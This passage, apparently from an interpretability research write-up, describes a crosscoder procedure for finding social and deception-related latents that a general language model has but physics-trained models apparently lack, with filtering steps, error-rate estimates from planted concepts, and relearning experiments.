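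They train a dedicated crosscoder with 65,536 latents on G1 and P1. They reserve 5% of the latents, or 3,277, for G1 and the same number for P1, which leaves 58,982 shared latents. Then they narrow down G1's reserved latents:

| Latents kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reserved for G1 | 3,277 |
| Labelled as social | 200 |
| Found in at least two of three runs | 120 |
| Not transferred by a linear map | 80 |
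| Not found by a refitted direction or a probe | 30 |

In the first round of filtering, a language model labels every reserved latent using the examples that activate it most strongly. The team keeps the 200 latents whose labels mention people, beliefs, feelings or deceit. Most of the other 3,077 either concern topics such as recipes, software and football, or never fire.

This cut will wrongly remove social latents whose labels don't sound social. For example, a flattery latent that fires most strongly on marketing copy might get the label "advertising". Reading a random sample of the discarded latents would give an estimate of how many social latents were lost. If a sample of 150 contains 3 social latents, the cut has probably lost about 60 (3/150 × 3,077), though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 175.

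Next, the team trains the crosscoder twice more from other seeds. They keep a latent only if at least one of the new runs has a matching latent in G1's reserved set. This removes 80 latents that may reflect only how one run happened to divide up the features.

It can also remove real features that the crosscoder finds only occasionally. If each run finds a feature with probability q, a feature found in the first run survives this cut with probability

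1 − (1 − q)²

This is 94% when q is 0.75 but only 36% when q is 0.2, and a rare concept such as bluffing could easily have a q that low. Requiring all three runs would be much stricter and would have removed four of the five political latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found.

Some of the 80 may have a match in another run's shared set. The team should list these separately, because such a match suggests that P1 has the feature too.

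### Testing the remaining 120

A reserved latent for G1 depends only on G1's activation, so the team can apply the latent's encoder to an activation mapped from another model. They fit a linear map from P1 to G1 on some wordings and test it on others. For 40 of the 120 latents, activations mapped from P1 make the latent fire on the right sentences nearly as well as activations mapped from G2 do. The team removes these 40 because P1 evidently carries the information.

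P1 may still lack some of the 40 concepts, because a map can detect a lie from words such as "truth" and "admitted". The untrained network again controls for this.

The opposite error is to keep a latent because the map was poor. Zhou and colleagues found that more flexible maps reproduced activations more accurately than a rotation did, but were worse at picking out the right translation of a sentence. A map with a small squared error can therefore still make sentences harder to tell apart. The team could try both kinds of map and remove a latent if either one transfers it.

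In the last filtering step, the team tests for each remaining concept with a refitted direction and a linear probe, neither of which relies on the map. The team keeps a latent only if both tests fail at every layer of P1 and P2 and both succeed on G2, which leaves thirty latents.

Searching every layer matters because the crosscoder covered only one layer of each model. When Kendiukhov compared SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of Geneformer, only 2 to 3% of latents had a match in the next layer. Differences between the SAEs themselves probably explain some of the mismatch, but a dictionary for one layer is clearly a poor guide to the others.

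Some of the 50 latents removed here may represent concepts that the physics models don't use, since a probe can succeed even when a model doesn't use the concept. Some removals will also be due to chance. If each test has a 5% false positive rate after correcting for the number of layers, the two tests together would remove up to about 8 of the 80 latents even if the physics models lacked all 80 concepts.

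### Social latents in the shared set

Reporting only the reserved latents, which suggest what P1 is missing, would be one-sided. A social latent in the shared set suggests that P1 has the concept, and the team finds 300 shared latents with social labels.

Those labels can be misleading if they come mostly from G1's examples. Ognev and colleagues tried two ways of labelling a shared dictionary. One gives each latent a single description, based on examples selected using all the models together. The other describes each latent separately for every model, using that model's strongest examples. The second way is safer here because physics shares many words with social life. A latent that fires in G1 when two people are attracted to each other might fire in P1 on the attraction between two charges.

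P1 must also activate the latent by itself. An ordinary crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs, so if G1 contributes 0.90 and P1 contributes 0.02, the latent fires at 0.92 and appears active in both models. When Ognev and colleagues retrained SPARC, the earlier method that selects latents jointly, it explained 63% of the variance in Gemma's activations. When the latents were selected using Gemma alone, that fell to 25%. A dictionary can therefore seem to fit one model well while relying on other models' activations to select the latents.

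The team can test P1 alone by replacing G1's contribution with its average value. A standard crosscoder is not trained to work this way, so it could fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. The test would be fairer if the team used only P1 or only G1 to select the shared latents in half of the training steps, as Ognev and colleagues did with their models.

Using P1 alone, the team tests each latent on two kinds of sentence. Some contain the expected word without the social meaning, such as "The data were in a sorry state", and others have the meaning without the word. Of the 300 latents, 260 respond only to the words and the other 40 respond to the context. One of those 40, for doubting somebody's claim, fires on "No other group has seen this signal", a kind of sentence physicists write about each other's work.

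It would be tempting to conclude that P1 has a shallow understanding of 260 social concepts, but the latents might be just as shallow in G1. In *fmxcoders* (2026), researchers trained crosscoders on several layers of a single model and sorted the clearest latents into semantic ones, which respond to meaning, and surface ones, which respond to things like punctuation and fragments of words. For four language models, standard crosscoders gave:

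| Semantic latents | Surface latents | Share semantic |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2,948 | 5% |
| 128 | 3,184 | 4% |
| 399 | 8,693 | 4% |
| 405 | 6,624 | 6% |

A different crosscoder design found between 1,200 and 3,300 semantic latents in the same models, so the dictionary caused much of the imbalance. These counts cover all kinds of latents, not just social ones, so they aren't a baseline for the 40 out of 300. The team needs to run the same sentences through G1 alone. The physics model really is different if 250 of the 300 latents respond to context in G1, but hardly different if only 50 do.

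The team should also compare the 40 latents with the 30 listed as missing. Suppose the list includes a latent for suspecting that someone is lying. P1's latent for doubting a claim is closely related, so the team should describe what is missing more narrowly, perhaps as suspicion about a person's motives.

### How often the procedure is wrong

To measure the error rate, the team plants 40 social concepts in another physics model, confirms that it has learned them all, and reruns the whole comparison. They count a concept as falsely absent if a latent for it survives every cut. This happens for 12 of the 40, so the false-absence rate is 30%.

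With only 40 concepts, that estimate is rough. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.3 and n = 40, this gives about 18% to 45%. The other 28 concepts can't all be counted as successes, because the dictionary may have had no latent for some of them. In those cases the procedure gives no result, which is different from detecting that the model has the concept.

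The rate doesn't mean that 30% of the 30 latents, or 9, are mistakes, because that also depends on how many concepts are really missing. Suppose the procedure correctly reports 80% of missing concepts, and a share m of all the social concepts examined is missing. The share of reported absences that are correct is then

0.8m / (0.8m + 0.3(1 − m))

If half of the concepts are missing, this is 73%, or about 22 of the 30 if each latent stands for a different concept. If only a tenth are missing, it is 23%, or about 7. Using the two ends of the interval for the false-absence rate gives 19 to 24 correct absences in the first case and 5 to 10 in the second. The team doesn't know m, which adds more uncertainty than having only 40 planted concepts.

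The error rate also applies only to this procedure. The crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues succeeded on all ten models with planted behaviours, while the design with designated shared latents succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five with 200 active latents and four with 400. The failures are missed differences, not false absences, but they show how much the result can depend on the dictionary. If the team changes the crosscoder, they need to measure the error rate again.

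### What the team could conclude

An honest report could say:

G1 has 30 latents for persons, minds and deception for which we found no linear counterpart in P1 or P2, but we found all 30 in G2. In a physics model that we knew had learned 40 social concepts, the same procedure missed 30% of them (95% interval 18% to 45%), so it probably also missed counterparts for some of the 30 latents in P1 or P2. At least 40 other social latents respond to context in P1.

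The comparison could not show that the physics models have no concept of deception. They might represent it nonlinearly, or split it into parts that don't match any of the 30 latents. The first filtering step may also have discarded relevant latents, so the list is uncertain and possibly incomplete.

The report also could not say that the physics models would find deception hard to learn. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested how much models learn about a skill when its training data are missing. They trained chess models only on games in which nobody gives check. When these models first faced a check, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 65 to 68% of games. For models trained on all the games, the figure was 68 to 71%. The restricted models were worse at recognising which moves were legal, but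 they had clearly learned much of what they needed from the rest of chess.

Marosi and Antal trained other chess models on text that included moves made in reply to check, but didn't train them to predict those moves. When they later did, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting the steps that prepared the optimizer for further training. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so they had a head start on this particular skill.

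Such a head start may barely show in a model's behaviour. Before it was trained on the digits that close a ring of atoms, a model of molecules written as text gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After two steps of training on them, the probability was 0.36.

Deception probably has much less in common with physics than check has with the rest of chess, so these savings may not carry over. Relearning can also be narrow. Training one chess model on replies to knight checks, which no piece can block, didn't help it in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

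The team could measure the head start directly by training P1 and an untrained network on the same text about deception and comparing how much text each needs to reach the same score. They would then repeat the test with scrambled labels. If P1 needs 1% as much text as the untrained network for deception but 10% as much for the scrambled labels, P1 already had much of what it needed to learn the concept, even if deception is correctly on the list of 30.
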